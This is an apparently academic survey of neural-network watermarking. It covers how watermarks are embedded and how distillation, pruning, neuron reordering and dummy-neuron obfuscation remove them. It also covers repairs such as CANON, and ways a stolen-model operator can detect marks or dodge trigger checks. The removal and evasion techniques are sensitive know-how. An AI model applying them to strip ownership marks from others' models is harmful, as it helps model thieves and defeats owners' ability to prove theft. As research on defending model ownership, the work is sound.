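The changes described so far start from the owner's weights. In distillation, the thief instead trains a new network, usually from random weights, to give the same answers as the original. Many different sets of weights produce nearly the same answers, and nothing in the training pushes the new weights toward the owner's. When the owner applies the secret matrix to the new network, they therefore get random bits.

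The new network may not have a layer of the right shape. Lukas and colleagues point out that the reading of a static mark is undefined for a different architecture (arrangement of layers), because the key works only on a list of a certain length. Marks in the activations have the same problem, because the new network's hidden layers compute their own intermediate values and the answers don't force these to match the original's.

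Marks in the outputs have a better chance, because the thief is copying outputs. But the thief copies only the answers to the inputs used for copying. Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, show the consequence with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes two numbers x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and should answer 1 if their sum exceeds 1. The owner also wants it to answer 1 whenever x₂ = −1, which never happens in normal use. This network does both:

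y = σ(R(x₁) + 2R(x₂) − R(x₂ + 2) + 1)

R replaces negative numbers with zero, σ is the sigmoid function, and a value of at least 0.5 counts as a 1. For ordinary inputs, the expression in brackets simplifies to x₁ + x₂ − 1, as intended. For x₂ = −1 it becomes x₁, which is never negative, so the output is 1.

A thief who queries the network with ordinary inputs and trains a copy on the answers gets

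y = σ(0.96R(x₁) + 1.08R(x₂) − 1)

This is almost the same function for ordinary inputs. For x₂ = −1, the expression in brackets is at most 0.96 − 1 = −0.04, so the copy outputs 0 and the mark is lost, even if the thief did not know it existed.

Jia and colleagues found a similar separation in a network for handwritten digits, whose triggers had a small white square in a corner. Some hidden units responded to the triggers and others to ordinary digits, and the copy needs only the units that respond to ordinary digits.

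The thief can also start distillation from the stolen weights instead of random ones. Bansal and colleagues found that a network trained this way kept 81% to 97% of its ordinary triggers when it learned from its own full probabilities, but 8% to 42% when it learned only from the most likely label. Learning from the full probabilities probably changes the weights little, because the network already produces those probabilities, at least for familiar pictures.

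### False answers that end up in the copy

*DAWN*, a system by Szyller and colleagues, puts the watermark in the answers that a thief uses to train a copy of a model. It returns some false answers, which become the trigger set of any copy that learns them.

DAWN uses a secret key to choose which answers to change. For each query, it computes a 256-bit hash, a number that looks random but is always the same for the same query and key. If the first 128 bits, read as a number, are below a set threshold, DAWN gives a false answer. The other 128 bits determine how it shuffles the leading class probabilities. Because the same query always gets the same answer, repeating it never reveals the deception. To give slightly altered versions of a picture the same treatment, DAWN can hash a coarse summary of the network's activations instead of the picture itself.

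The number of false answers depends on how certain the owner wants to be. Szyller and colleagues assume a million customers, each with a separate trigger set, and allow a copy to miss half of its triggers. To keep the chance of a false match with any of the million sets to at most 1 in 2⁶⁴, they need 109 triggers with ten classes, 47 with 43 classes and 27 with 256 classes. They assume that a thief needs about 25,500 to 160,000 queries, depending on the network, so 0.03% to 0.43% of the answers are false.

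The copies learned most of these errors. In six tests, they matched 71% to 100% of their triggers, above the 50% threshold.

However, the thief can distil the first copy into a second one with fresh queries. The first copy gives no deliberately false answers, so the second has little opportunity to learn the triggers. Szyller and colleagues found that second copies matched only 3% to 18% of them. How much accuracy fell depended on the thief's data. With plenty of natural photographs, it fell only from 97.7% to 97.3% on traffic signs and from 88.4% to 84.9% on CIFAR-10. With few real pictures, the first copies were already poor, at 46% to 71% accuracy, and the second copies were between 30% and 49% accurate.

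The traffic-sign copy matched 18% of its triggers, while guessing among 43 classes would match about 2%. This would be strong evidence if the owner already suspected one particular customer. But an owner who had to search the trigger sets of a million customers would expect a few to match as well by chance.

Szyller and colleagues conclude that pruning removes DAWN's mark only at the expense of accuracy, but one of their six networks is an exception. When half the weights in the copy of the traffic-sign network were removed at random, the share of triggers that still worked fell from 73% to 33%, below the threshold for detecting the mark, while accuracy fell only from 97.7% to 97.4%.

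DAWN protects only the answers of the service. Someone who steals the owner's file gets weights that never contained the mark.

### Triggers that share features with the task

Jia and colleagues keep the mark in the owner's network but prevent the separation seen in their small example by using entangled triggers, which rely on the same features as ordinary inputs. A copy that learns those features from ordinary queries should then learn the mark too.

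The owner takes pictures from one class, such as the digit 1, adds a small pattern, and assigns them to another class, such as 9. An extra term in the loss then makes the activations for these triggers overlap with the activations for real nines. The term uses the soft nearest neighbour loss, which measures how thoroughly two groups of points mix:

S = −(1/N) Σ_i log [ Σ_(j in i's group) e^(−‖x_i − x_j‖²/T) / Σ_k e^(−‖x_i − x_k‖²/T) ]

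The points x are lists of activations, both inner sums leave out point i itself, and T sets how quickly the influence of distant points fades. If every point's neighbours belong to its own group, the fraction is close to 1 and S is close to 0. If two equally large groups mix completely, the fraction is about one half and S is about 0.69. The total loss is

L = L_task − κ Σ S

with one S for each layer where the owner wants the overlap. Because of the minus sign, training raises S and mixes the groups. A larger κ makes the mark more robust but lowers accuracy.

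To test the method, Jia and colleagues let the thief use the owner's own training pictures, with the marked network's answers as labels. The table gives the share of triggers that received the owner's label, minus the share for an unmarked network:

| Task | Ordinary triggers, owner's network | Ordinary triggers, copy | Entangled triggers, owner's network | Entangled triggers, copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
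| Handwritten digits | 100.0% | 0.3% | 99.9% | 65.7% |
| Clothing | 98.8% | 9.0% | 87.8% | 58.1% |
| Spoken commands | 98.7% | 3.6% | 96.5% | 41.7% |
| Clothing, deeper network | 75.6% | 5.7% | 94.2% | 24.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.9% | 7.8% | 25.7% | 18.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8.4% | 8.3% | 67.9% | 21.6% |

On average, copies kept 38% of the entangled triggers and 6% of the ordinary ones. The owner's network lost an average of 0.8 percentage points of accuracy. The largest loss was 3.3 points, in the deeper network for clothing.

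The evidence is strong for the first three tasks but weaker for the CIFAR-10 photographs. On these, even the owner's network gave the desired label to few triggers of either kind. Adi and colleagues had achieved the desired label for 100% of triggers on the same task, so the ordinary triggers here are a poor comparison. Results for the copies varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 12 points around the mean of 18.7%.

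Jia and colleagues calculate that fewer than 100 queries are enough to recognise a copy with 95% confidence. At that level, however, an owner would wrongly flag about one in twenty networks that are not copies.

Another way to make a watermark survive distillation is to look for inputs whose unusual answers tend to pass from a network to its copies. Bansal and colleagues describe one such scheme, whose inventors had to train 72 networks to find these inputs.

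### A guarantee within a fixed distance

Each of these schemes resisted the attacks its inventors tried, but a better attack might still succeed. Bansal and colleagues prove a lower limit on trigger matches that holds for every change to the weights up to a certain size. They measure size by ‖δ‖, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the weights.

The proof requires a different way of reading the triggers. The owner makes many copies of the suspect network, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every weight, counts the matches in each copy, and takes the median. Call this median h₅₀(θ) for a network with weights θ, and let h_p(θ) be the value that a share p of the noisy copies do not exceed. Then

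h₅₀(θ + δ) ≥ h_p(θ) for every ‖δ‖ < ε, where p = Φ(−ε/σ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Changing the weights moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. If the centre moves by one standard deviation, σ, the probability of an outcome can rise from 15.9% to at most 50%. Suppose only 15.9% of the noisy copies of the original network match fewer than 51% of the triggers. For any network within a distance σ of the original, at most half the noisy copies match fewer than 51%, so the median match rate is still at least 51%.

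That result was for CIFAR-10 at a distance of 1, with σ = 1 and 10,000 noisy copies. At 0.8, the guaranteed share was 93%, and at 1.2 it was 5%. To make the triggers withstand the noise, the owner also adds noise to the weights while training on them. This roughly doubled the computing needed for training and lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89.3% to 86.0%. Tartaglione and colleagues had used noisy copies for the opposite purpose, to make a network depend on the exact values of its marked weights.

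Ordinary fine-tuning soon moves a network out of the guaranteed region. With a small learning rate, the CIFAR-10 network moved a distance of 2.85 in the first epoch, so it passed a distance of 1 after about a third of an epoch. With a learning rate ten times as high, it moved almost 20.

A guarantee that covers weight changes larger than 1.8 would be useful, because fine-tuning can move the weights much further than that without harming the network, and an owner would want to recognise the resulting copies. Bansal and colleagues consider such a guarantee meaningless because the most damaging change of size 1.8 reduces accuracy to 8.4%, no better than guessing, but that is only one of many possible changes of that size.

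The guarantee also does not cover a network that a thief distils from scratch, because distance from the original is not a useful measure for such a network. It applies only to the noisy reading, so it requires white-box access. It concerns only the number of matches, so the owner still has to show that an unrelated network would not produce them.

In practice, the noisy reading often worked well beyond the guaranteed distance. After 50 epochs of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, it still matched 100% of the triggers. Ordinary queries to the same network matched 9% to 11%, slightly fewer than for a network marked without noise. However, all the triggers had the same label, so a network so noisy that it gave every picture that label would also score 100%. The figure therefore needs to be compared with results from unmarked networks. When the thief combined distillation with a penalty on the weights,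 the noisy reading fell to zero on all three image collections.

### Eleven schemes under the same attacks

Lukas and colleagues compared static, activation and output marks in networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They counted a mark as removed if the altered network fell below the detection threshold and lost no more than five percentage points of accuracy. To set the thresholds, they tried to read each kind of mark from 20 or 30 unmarked networks and allowed about one false alarm in 20. This favours the owner, since on CIFAR-10 only 16 matches out of 100 were enough to detect a mark made with Adi and colleagues' scheme, and 58 correct bits out of 100 were enough for Uchida's. They also let both the owner and the attacker use the best of several settings, so that a poor choice would not decide the result.

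No scheme survived every attack. The table shows two kinds of copying. In retraining, the thief trains a new network with the same architecture on the marked network's outputs. In transfer learning, the thief starts from a network that somebody else trained for another task.

| Mark | After retraining | After transfer learning |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (Uchida and colleagues, DeepMarks) | Lost | Lost |
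| Activations (DeepSigns) | Lost | Lost |
| Abstract images (Adi and colleagues) | Lost | Lost |
| Visible pattern or unrelated images (Zhang and colleagues) | Lost | Lost |
| Noise pattern (Zhang and colleagues) | Lost | Survived on ImageNet only |
| Near the boundary (Le Merrer and colleagues) | Survived on ImageNet only | Lost |
| Entangled triggers (Jia and colleagues) | Survived | Lost |
| False answers (*DAWN*) | Survived on CIFAR-10 only | Survived on CIFAR-10 only |

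The eleventh scheme, BlackMarks, survived transfer learning only on ImageNet. Lukas and colleagues' text and table conflict on whether it survived retraining. They also conflict on whether DAWN survived transfer learning on CIFAR-10. According to the text, this attack removed every mark, but the table lists DAWN as surviving.

The entangled triggers survived retraining on both collections, as Jia and colleagues had intended. Lukas and colleagues suggest that the mark lies in the network's low-level features, the simple shapes and textures that its early layers detect. A thief who starts from another trained network already has such features and doesn't need to learn the owner's. Even so, on ImageNet these triggers were the hardest to remove without losing accuracy, and the best attack lowered it by three percentage points. For the other schemes the loss was at most two points, and on CIFAR-10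 it was less than one.

DAWN failed on both datasets when the thief queried the model with several variations of each image and averaged the answers, so the true answers outweighed the false one. Combining transfer learning with softened training labels removed all eleven watermarks.

These attacks needed little computing but a lot of suitable data. Transfer learning on ImageNet took 23 hours on one rented processor and cost about $10, compared with 100 hours and $43 for training a network from scratch. But it needed at least 500,000 pictures of the right kind, though they did not have to be labeled. For CIFAR-10, about 5,000 were enough. Copying was much less effective when the thief had only pictures from a different source. On CIFAR-10, it removed only the marks in the weights and activations. All the output marks tested survived, though the test did not include DAWN. On ImageNet, the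 thief could not produce an accurate copy.

A thief who has the file can remove a mark with much smaller changes. Uchida's mark withstood every modification of the existing weights except one that Lukas and colleagues designed for it. Extraction uses only the average of a layer's filters, so a small shift aimed at that average damages the mark far more than the network's accuracy, which a little further training restores. On ImageNet, marks in the weights and activations took the least time to remove. Lukas and colleagues made the DeepSigns mark unreadable with no loss of accuracy by reordering the units of a hidden layer, which does not change the network's answers.

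## Can a static watermark become unreadable while the network behaves the same?

Yes, because many different sets of weights compute exactly the same function. Suppose a hidden layer has n neurons and the next layer adds up their activations:

y = v₁ g(w₁ · x) + v₂ g(w₂ · x) + … + v_n g(w_n · x)

Here w_i holds the incoming weights of neuron i, and v_i is its outgoing weight. The order of the terms doesn't affect a sum, so anyone can swap two neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, without changing the network's answer to any input. A layer of 512 neurons, like those in the digit classifier, has 512! possible orders, a number with 1,167 digits.

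The size of the weights is also partly arbitrary. If g replaces negative numbers with zero, then g(az) = a g(z) for any positive a, so multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and offset by a and dividing its outgoing weights by a leaves the network's output unchanged.

### What happens to the message

Uchida's reader needs every weight in its expected place. In the four-weight example, the marked list (0.18, −0.03, 0.47, 0.11) gave the message 11. Swapping the second and third weights changes the projections to about −0.07 and 0.62, and the message becomes 01. Rescaling can also change the message. Halving the third weight moves the second projection from 0.12 to −0.12, and the message becomes 10.

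Averaging protects the message if someone reorders the marked layer's filters, but not if they reorder the previous layer's filters. Multiplying all the weights in the marked layer by the same positive number leaves Uchida's message intact, since no projection changes sign. The same multiplication can ruin a message written with dither modulation, which uses intervals of fixed width.

Altering a network without changing the function it computes does not affect watermarks in its outputs, because the network still gives the same output for every input, including triggers. The GradSigns watermark also remains readable, because it is in the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which depends only on that function.

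Static software watermarks were judged flawed in 1999 because it is easy to rewrite a program without changing what it does. Someone can do the same to a neural network by reordering its neurons, without understanding how the network works.

Marks in the activations are dynamic, but reordering units affects them too, as Lukas and colleagues found with DeepSigns. In the three-unit layer from the earlier example, average activations of (0.8, 0.3, 0.5) gave the message 10. Swapping the first two units changes the averages to (0.3, 0.8, 0.5) and the projections to −0.25 and 0.15, so the message becomes 01. Reordering earlier layers doesn't affect the mark, because each unit in the marked layer still computes the same value for the same picture. The success of this kind of attack therefore depends on whether the owner reads the mark inside the network or at its outputs.

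### Neurons that change nothing

Yan, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation*, also changed the number of neurons by adding "dummy neurons", which leave the network's output unchanged. The simplest ones have outgoing weights of zero. Others come in groups with identical incoming weights, so they produce the same activation, and outgoing weights that sum to zero, so their contributions cancel. The method can also split an existing neuron into several whose combined contribution equals the original's. Reordering and rescaling the neurons then makes the additions hard to spot. The method requires no training, data or knowledge of the watermark.

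They tested the method on nine published schemes. Five read the mark from the weights and two from the activations. The other two are "passport" schemes, which tie the message to the layers that rescale activations. The method did not change how well the networks performed. For example, the network with Uchida's mark had an accuracy of 91.55% both before and after.

Most of the watermark readers could not run at first because their keys no longer fitted the enlarged layers. That failure alone would mean little in a dispute, since an expert would investigate a layer of the wrong size. Yan and colleagues therefore cut each layer back to its expected size by removing the neurons with the smallest weights, then read the marks again. Most messages were still close to random. In one passport scheme, the text "this is my signature" came out as gibberish, with 51.25% of its bits wrong. Adding less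 than 5% more neurons was usually enough to push the errors past the removal threshold, which ranged from 34.5% to 46.3% of the bits, depending on the scheme.

One of the nine may be an exception. It stores a QR code in the pattern of weights that pruning has removed. The paper describes this scheme as robust once the changed size is accounted for, but also reports that the recovered code was still badly distorted.

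### Putting neurons back in order

If an owner tried one order after another until the message appeared, the match would be worthless as evidence. The marked layer in Uchida's main experiment has 64 input channels, which can be arranged in about 10⁸⁹ orders, while a 256-bit message has only about 10⁷⁷ possible values. On average, about a trillion orders of an unmarked layer would therefore give the owner's message exactly. The owner has to restore the order without using the message.

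Li, Wang and Zhu (2021), in *Fostering the Robustness of White-Box Deep Neural Network Watermarks by Neuron Alignment*, recognise each neuron by its responses:

1. The owner assigns every neuron in the marked layer a code of 160 binary digits.
2. The owner creates 160 artificial pictures, one for each digit, and adjusts them until each neuron's activation is close to 0 or 2.5, as its code requires.
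3. To check a suspect network, the owner feeds in the pictures, matches each neuron to the nearest code, puts the neurons back in order and reads the mark as usual.

Reading a static mark then begins with a dynamic step, because the owner has to run the network on secret inputs.

Without this alignment, no check succeeded after reordering. The table shows the share of checks that succeeded with alignment for ResNet-18, averaged over three image collections. MTLSign is the activation scheme from the capacity comparison. When adjusting the "hardened" pictures, the owner also accounted for fine-tuned and pruned versions of the network.

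| Change to the network | Uchida, basic pictures | Uchida, hardened pictures | MTLSign, basic pictures | MTLSign, hardened pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering | 95.7% | 95.5% | 99.1% | 98.6% |
| Fine-tuning and reordering | 69.4% | 90.3% | 79.9% | 87.9% |
| Pruning and reordering | 54.4% | 74.3% | 75.4% | 83.9% |

Li and colleagues calculate that the codes can tolerate errors in up to 40% of their digits. Their formula gives only an upper limit, and no set of codes this size can guarantee that tolerance. Among any 64 binary codes of length 160, at least two differ in no more than 81 places, so 41 errors can make one neuron look like another. Rescaling also changes the responses, so Li and colleagues suggest normalising the weights first.

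De Sousa Trias, Mitrea and colleagues (2023), in *Find the Lady*, object that this method never restores every neuron to its place and that its inventors tried it only on early layers. They instead match each neuron in the original network to the neuron in the suspect network whose incoming weights point in the most similar direction. Scaling a neuron's incoming weights by one positive number does not change their direction, so it does not hide the neuron. In the layer they examined, their method put every neuron back in place after the network had been fine-tuned for 2% of the original training time.

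They also tried sorting the neurons by the overall size of their weights, which would not require the original. The sizes were too similar for this to work, with some differing by only about 0.00001. Rounding the weights scrambled the order before it affected accuracy.

### CANON and the producer-consumer argument

Restoring the order of the neurons is not enough if someone has also added new ones. *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents CANON, a program that removes the added neurons. It treats each layer as a producer of activations and every layer that uses those activations as a consumer. If someone adds neurons to a producer without changing what the network does, the weights in every consumer have to compensate. CANON uses these constraints to find the additions and undo them.

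For example, suppose a neuron feeds one later layer with weight 0.6 and another with weight −0.2, and someone splits it into two identical neurons. The first of these layers might now use the weights 0.25 and 0.35, and the second 0.1 and −0.3, but each pair has to add up to the original weight. For a group of dummy neurons that cancel out, the weights have to add up to zero in every layer they feed.

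To undo such changes, CANON runs the network on a set of probe inputs and groups the neurons that are active for the same inputs. Within each group, it looks for neurons whose activations are always proportional to each other. It then adds up their outgoing weights for each consumer, adjusting for the proportion. If the total is close to zero for every consumer, it deletes the neurons. Otherwise, it merges them into one.

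Let a be the activations of the enlarged layer and c those of the compact one. If a = Mc, a consumer that computed Wa can compute (WM)c instead and get the same result. In the example, M is a column of two ones, so WM is 0.25 + 0.35 = 0.6 for the first consumer and 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2 for the second. CANON makes this replacement in every consumer. Where a network adds two branches together, CANON adjusts both because their neurons have to stay in matching positions.

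Jiang and colleagues tested CANON on four kinds of convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, with versions of the nine schemes that Yan and colleagues had attacked. They combined different kinds of dummy neurons with reordering and rescaling. They also tested one of the networks on CIFAR-100. They report full recovery in every run with no loss of accuracy, usually in less than a minute. CANON removed nothing from networks that nobody had tampered with.

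"Full recovery" means that the marked layers matched those of the owner's clean copy after allowing for reordering and rescaling. Most messages read without that copy were still close to random. For Uchida's mark in ResNet-18, a direct reading of the cleaned-up network got 43% to 60% of the bits right, depending on the attack. When the attack didn't deliberately reorder and rescale neurons, a direct reading recovered Uchida's entire message for three of the five kinds of added structure. CANON can therefore find the extra neurons without the original, but the owner generally still needs the original to put the remaining neurons in order. The owner might be able to use Li and colleagues' pictures for this instead.

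RIGA, which reads the weights through a trained network, did much better, with about 90% or more of the bits correct in direct readings. But the weights it read were as scrambled as those in the other tests, so an owner would first have to check that RIGA's reader doesn't return the same message for unmarked networks.

In 2023, Yan and colleagues had already used a clean-up procedure that removed the dummy neurons but left the marks unreadable. They expected that an owner with the original network could recover the marks. CANON adds a repair that works in networks with branches and against mixtures of edits, and it requires no information about how the attacker made them.

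The producer-consumer argument shows that added neurons must be redundant in some way. CANON looks for neurons that do nothing or are proportional to one another, and the tests included only these kinds. The tested edits also preserved the network's function exactly, so the results do not show how well CANON would work if the thief fine-tuned the network afterwards.

### Transformers

CANON does not carry its changes through attention or through layer normalisation, which brings each list of activations to a standard scale. Transformers, the networks behind large language models, normally contain both in every block.

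Each block also has two ordinary layers with hidden neurons between them. Neurons added there affect only the second layer, so the argument should still apply. The main difficulty is the transformer's shared list of activations. Every block takes its input from this list, usually through a normalisation layer, and adds its results back to it. Changing the list's layout therefore affects weights throughout the network, but CANON stops at the first barrier.

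*Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) lists changes to a transformer's weights that leave its output the same. These include reordering the main list of numbers passed between layers, if the same order is used throughout the network, and reordering the hidden neurons or the attention heads, parallel units that each compare words in their own way. Rescaling the weights around a normalisation layer also preserves the output.

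Attention also allows changes that mix entries together without changing the result. To compare two words, an attention head computes a list q for one and a list k for the other, multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. For q = (1, 2) and k = (3, 1), the score is 3 + 2 = 5. Adding the first entry of q to its second, and subtracting the second entry of k from its first, gives (1, 3) and (2, 1), and the score is still 2 + 3 = 5. Someone can build this change into the weights that produce q and k, or apply any other invertible matrix on one side and undo its effect on the other. The 3 in the new q is the sum of both old entries, so reordering and rescaling cannot restore the original list.

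Many language models encode the positions of words by rotating pairs of these entries. In such models, the matrix can only rotate and scale each pair. This still allows a continuous range of changes, whereas the neurons in a layer can be reordered in only a finite number of ways.

An owner can instead base the mark on quantities that stay the same, such as the attention scores. In *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) adjust secretly chosen rows of the table that turns words into numbers, so that the rows satisfy equations derived from products of q and k. Before reading the mark, the owner restores the table's order by comparing it with the original. They argue from the design that the mark resists reordering, rescaling and multiplication by invertible matrices, but their main experiments test pruning, lower precision, fine-tuning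 and averaging several customers' copies.

For transformers, it is therefore still unknown whether an owner can find and remove structure that a thief has added to the main list, and whether the owner could then read an ordinary weight mark without the original.

### Is the weakness in the mark or the reader?

The weakness of Uchida's mark is mainly in the reader. Reordering and rescaling are reversible, so they destroy no information. De Sousa Trias and colleagues say the signature is still there, but the reader fails to retrieve it. Yan and colleagues likewise conclude that the verification procedures of the nine schemes need to change.

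However, a better reader requires the owner to keep the marked original or a set of pictures that identifies the neurons, in addition to the key. If the suspect's neurons match the original's one by one, that is already strong evidence that the two networks have a common origin. The mark then mainly adds the information in its message, such as which customer received the copy.

Some designs try to make the mark less dependent on order. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Resistance of Neural Network Watermarking to Fine-tuning*, put the mark into the frequency components of each filter, which describe how its weights vary from one position to the next. They prove that the components stay with their filter when someone reorders the filters in the marked layer. But each component is a list with one entry for each input channel, so reordering the previous layer still shuffles those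 entries, as it does Uchida's list.

A watermark that consists only of the order of a network's parts is vulnerable to reordering. Fernandez and colleagues identify customers by giving each one a differently arranged copy of the same transformer. They choose one of 256 orders for the attention heads in each layer and one of 256 for the hidden neurons. In a model with 32 layers, this gives a 64-byte message, which the owner reads by comparing the copy with the original. The entire message survived both fine-tuning and the removal of half the weights. But a customer who knows the method can rearrange the copy again without changing how the model behaves. The owner could then still recognise the model as an unauthorised copy but could no longer tell who had leaked it.

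## Can an outsider tell that a network is marked?

An outsider may want to know whether a network carries a mark, where the mark is, and what message it contains. A thief who knows a mark exists has a reason to attack it. One who also knows which layer holds it can damage that layer and leave the rest of the network alone. A thief who can read the message might learn which customer's copy they have.

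Someone who can only query a network learns almost nothing about a static mark, because a marked network and an unmarked one can give identical answers. Someone who has the weights can examine them directly.

### The spread of the weights

*Attacks on Digital Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* (Wang and Kerschbaum, 2019) showed that Uchida's extra loss term visibly widens the spread of the weights in the marked layer. According to Li, Wang and Barni, this increase in variance reveals the mark and lets an outsider estimate the length of the message.

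A longer message needs a wider spread because of the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The dot product of two lists, S · w, is never larger than the length of S times the length of w, where the length ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Suppose the message has T bits, all equal to 1, w has M entries, and the projections X_j · w average m.

1. Adding up the projections gives S · w = Tm, where S is the sum of the T rows of the secret matrix.
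2. Each entry of S is a sum of T independent random numbers with variance 1, so its typical size is √T. With M entries, the length of S is about √(TM).
3. By the inequality, Tm ≤ √(TM) ‖w‖, so ‖w‖ ≥ m√(T/M).
4. Dividing by √M gives the typical size of an entry of w, which is at least m√T/M.

For a fixed margin m, the smallest possible variance is therefore proportional to the message's length, and the standard deviation grows with the square root of that length. A message with some zeros gives the same result, because we can reverse the signs of the corresponding rows.

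Uchida's main experiment had T = 256, M = 576 and a typical margin of about 7.6, if the published losses are averages per bit. The averaged weights must therefore have a typical size of at least 7.6 × 16/576 = 0.21. An unmarked network's loss of 1.07 corresponds to projections of typical size 2, and so to averaged weights of about 0.08. The mark therefore made the averaged weights at least two and a half times as large. Uchida and colleagues looked mainly at the shape of the distribution, which stayed close to normal.

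An owner can keep the spread of the weights almost unchanged by accepting a smaller margin, though this also makes the mark less robust. In *Adam and the Ants*, Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Pérez-González (2020) added 256 bits to a network that removes noise from photographs, and stopped training as soon as every bit read correctly. With ordinary gradient descent and a secret matrix with orthogonal rows, the variance of the weights after training was 0.001192, compared with the 0.001193 predicted by their formula. By the same formula, the mark accounted for less than 3% of that variance.

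The outsider also needs to know what spread to expect. Other layers of the same network may show the usual shape of the distribution, but Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Pérez-González point out that its width can differ from layer to layer. Unmarked networks with the same structure and training would be a better comparison, if the outsider can get them. A layer with an unusually wide distribution would then suggest both that the network is marked and where the mark is.

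An outsider cannot learn the content of the message from the spread. Reversing the signs in a row of the matrix flips that row's bit and gives an equally likely row, so without the matrix, every message of a given length fits the weights equally well.

### What the Adam optimiser does to the weights

Uchida and colleagues trained their network with stochastic gradient descent, which changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. Many developers instead use Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step for each weight separately. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient.

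This division makes Uchida's mark easy to notice. Early in training, the gradient of the watermark loss hardly changes from one step to the next. If a weight's gradient stays near some value g, the first average is about g and the square root is about |g|, so their ratio is about +1 or −1. Weights then move at about the same speed whether their gradients are large or small, and differ only in direction. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Pérez-González compare the weights to ants following an established path.

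In one of their runs, the learning rate was 0.000001 and the message could be read correctly after 32,140 steps. A weight that moved in the same direction at every step would have changed by about 0.032. The histogram of the changes in the weights had two spikes, at −0.031 and +0.031, so many weights had changed by nearly that much. The original weights had a standard deviation of only about 0.035, and the histogram of the finished weights also had two spikes.

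The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures the change in shape. It is zero for two identical distributions and grows as they differ. The values below assume an outsider who does not know the normal width of the distribution. "Random" refers to Uchida's kind of matrix, and "orthogonal" to a matrix whose rows are at right angles to each other.

| Secret matrix | Gradient descent | Adam, small λ | Adam, large λ | Adam with BOP, small λ | Adam with BOP, large λ |
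|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.047 | 0.088 | 0.211 | 0.045 | 0.027 |
| Orthogonal | 0.021 | 0.028 | 0.471 | 0.020 | 0.023 |

Adam makes the mark less obvious when the matrix is orthogonal and λ is small, because its divergence was then close to that of gradient descent. The changes to the weights still formed two spikes, but an outsider can see those only by subtracting the original weights. An outsider could do that if the owner had marked a network that was already public.

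Their remedy is block-orthonormal projections (BOP). At each step, the owner multiplies the layer's weights and gradients by a secret matrix that acts as a rotation, updates the rotated weights with Adam, and then rotates them back. Adam still takes equal steps, but in the rotated coordinates. Rotating back mixes many of these steps in each actual weight, so the spikes disappear. The network removed noise about as well with BOP as without it.

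Hiding which layer is marked makes an attack do more damage to the network's output. To make 2% of the mark's bits unreadable, an attacker had to prune 82% of the weights in the marked layer. If the attacker knew the layer and pruned only that one, the quality of the cleaned-up photographs fell from about 32 decibels to about 25. If the attacker didn't know the layer and had to prune every layer by the same amount, it fell to less than 18. These tests compare histograms and measure the quality lost to pruning, but they do not include a detector trained to recognise marked networks.

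### RIGA trains the mark against a detector

In *RIGA* (2019), Wang and Kerschbaum defended against their own attack by making secrecy a training objective. A second network, the detector D, receives the weights of a layer and estimates whether they come from an unmarked network. The owner trains D on weights from 500 unmarked networks and on the current weights w of the network that will carry the mark. The owner sorts the weights by size before feeding them to D, because the order of the neurons is arbitrary.

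The owner alternates between training the detector and training the marked network, whose loss is

E = E₀ + λ₁E_wat − λ₂ log D(w)

D(w) is close to 1 if the detector classifies the weights as unmarked, and the last term is then close to zero. If the detector classifies them as marked, D(w) is close to 0 and the term becomes large. The marked network therefore has to do its task, carry the message and look unmarked to the detector. In the experiments, λ₁ was 0.01 and λ₂ was 0.1.

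RIGA also replaces Uchida's secret matrix with a trained network that extracts the message, but the owner can use the hiding method with either. Wang and Kerschbaum tried the hiding method with Uchida's scheme, DeepSigns and RIGA. They tested all three against a detection attack proposed by Shafieinejad and colleagues, in which the attacker trains a classifier on marked and unmarked networks. In their test, the attacker had 1,024 networks of each kind and knew the training data, the network's structure and the marked layer.

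Without hiding, the classifier was more than 90% accurate for all three schemes on networks for handwritten digits. With hiding, its accuracy rarely rose above 60% (guessing would give 50%). Even a dynamic mark can show up in a static inspection, as it did with DeepSigns, because training a network to produce the mark changes its weights.

Hiding the mark had little effect on the ordinary task. The table gives the mean accuracy of networks without a mark and with a 256-bit RIGA mark:

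| Task | Without a mark | With RIGA |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 97.92% | 97.80% |
| Gender from photographs of faces | 95.05% | 96.15% |
| Opinion expressed in food reviews | 83.89% | 83.33% |

The ranges that contained 95% of the trained networks overlapped for every task.

The result is more convincing because few thieves could train 2,048 networks for comparison, as the attacker in this test did. It is still much weaker than the paper's definition of a covert mark, which requires that no efficient program can tell marked networks from unmarked ones. RIGA trains the mark to evade one kind of detector, and a detector that looked at other features, such as relations between weights in different layers, might do better. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the owner has to train hundreds of unmarked networks first. Later work on RIGA, including the attack by Yan and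 colleagues and the CANON repair, examined whether the owner could still read the mark, not whether an outsider could detect it.

An outsider who trains their own reader is unlikely to recover the contents of a RIGA mark. Wang and Kerschbaum put the same logo into two networks with the same structure and training data. The reader trained for the first network returned only an extremely blurred image from the second.

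### Spotting triggers

An outsider with query access could also try pictures at random to find a trigger, but the owner can choose triggers from an enormous number of possible pictures. Even if the outsider finds one, the network's answer may not look suspicious. Any label for an abstract image would seem arbitrary, so "automobile" would not stand out. It is more revealing if the network labels a photograph of a car "airplane".

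A thief who runs a stolen network as a service is in a better position, because the owner has to send the triggers to the service to check the network. The thief can look for unusual queries and refuse to answer them, or return random labels. *Reliable Model Watermarking* describes this as an inherent flaw of triggers that differ from the main task's data, because the network memorises them through shortcuts that a thief can exploit to evade the check.

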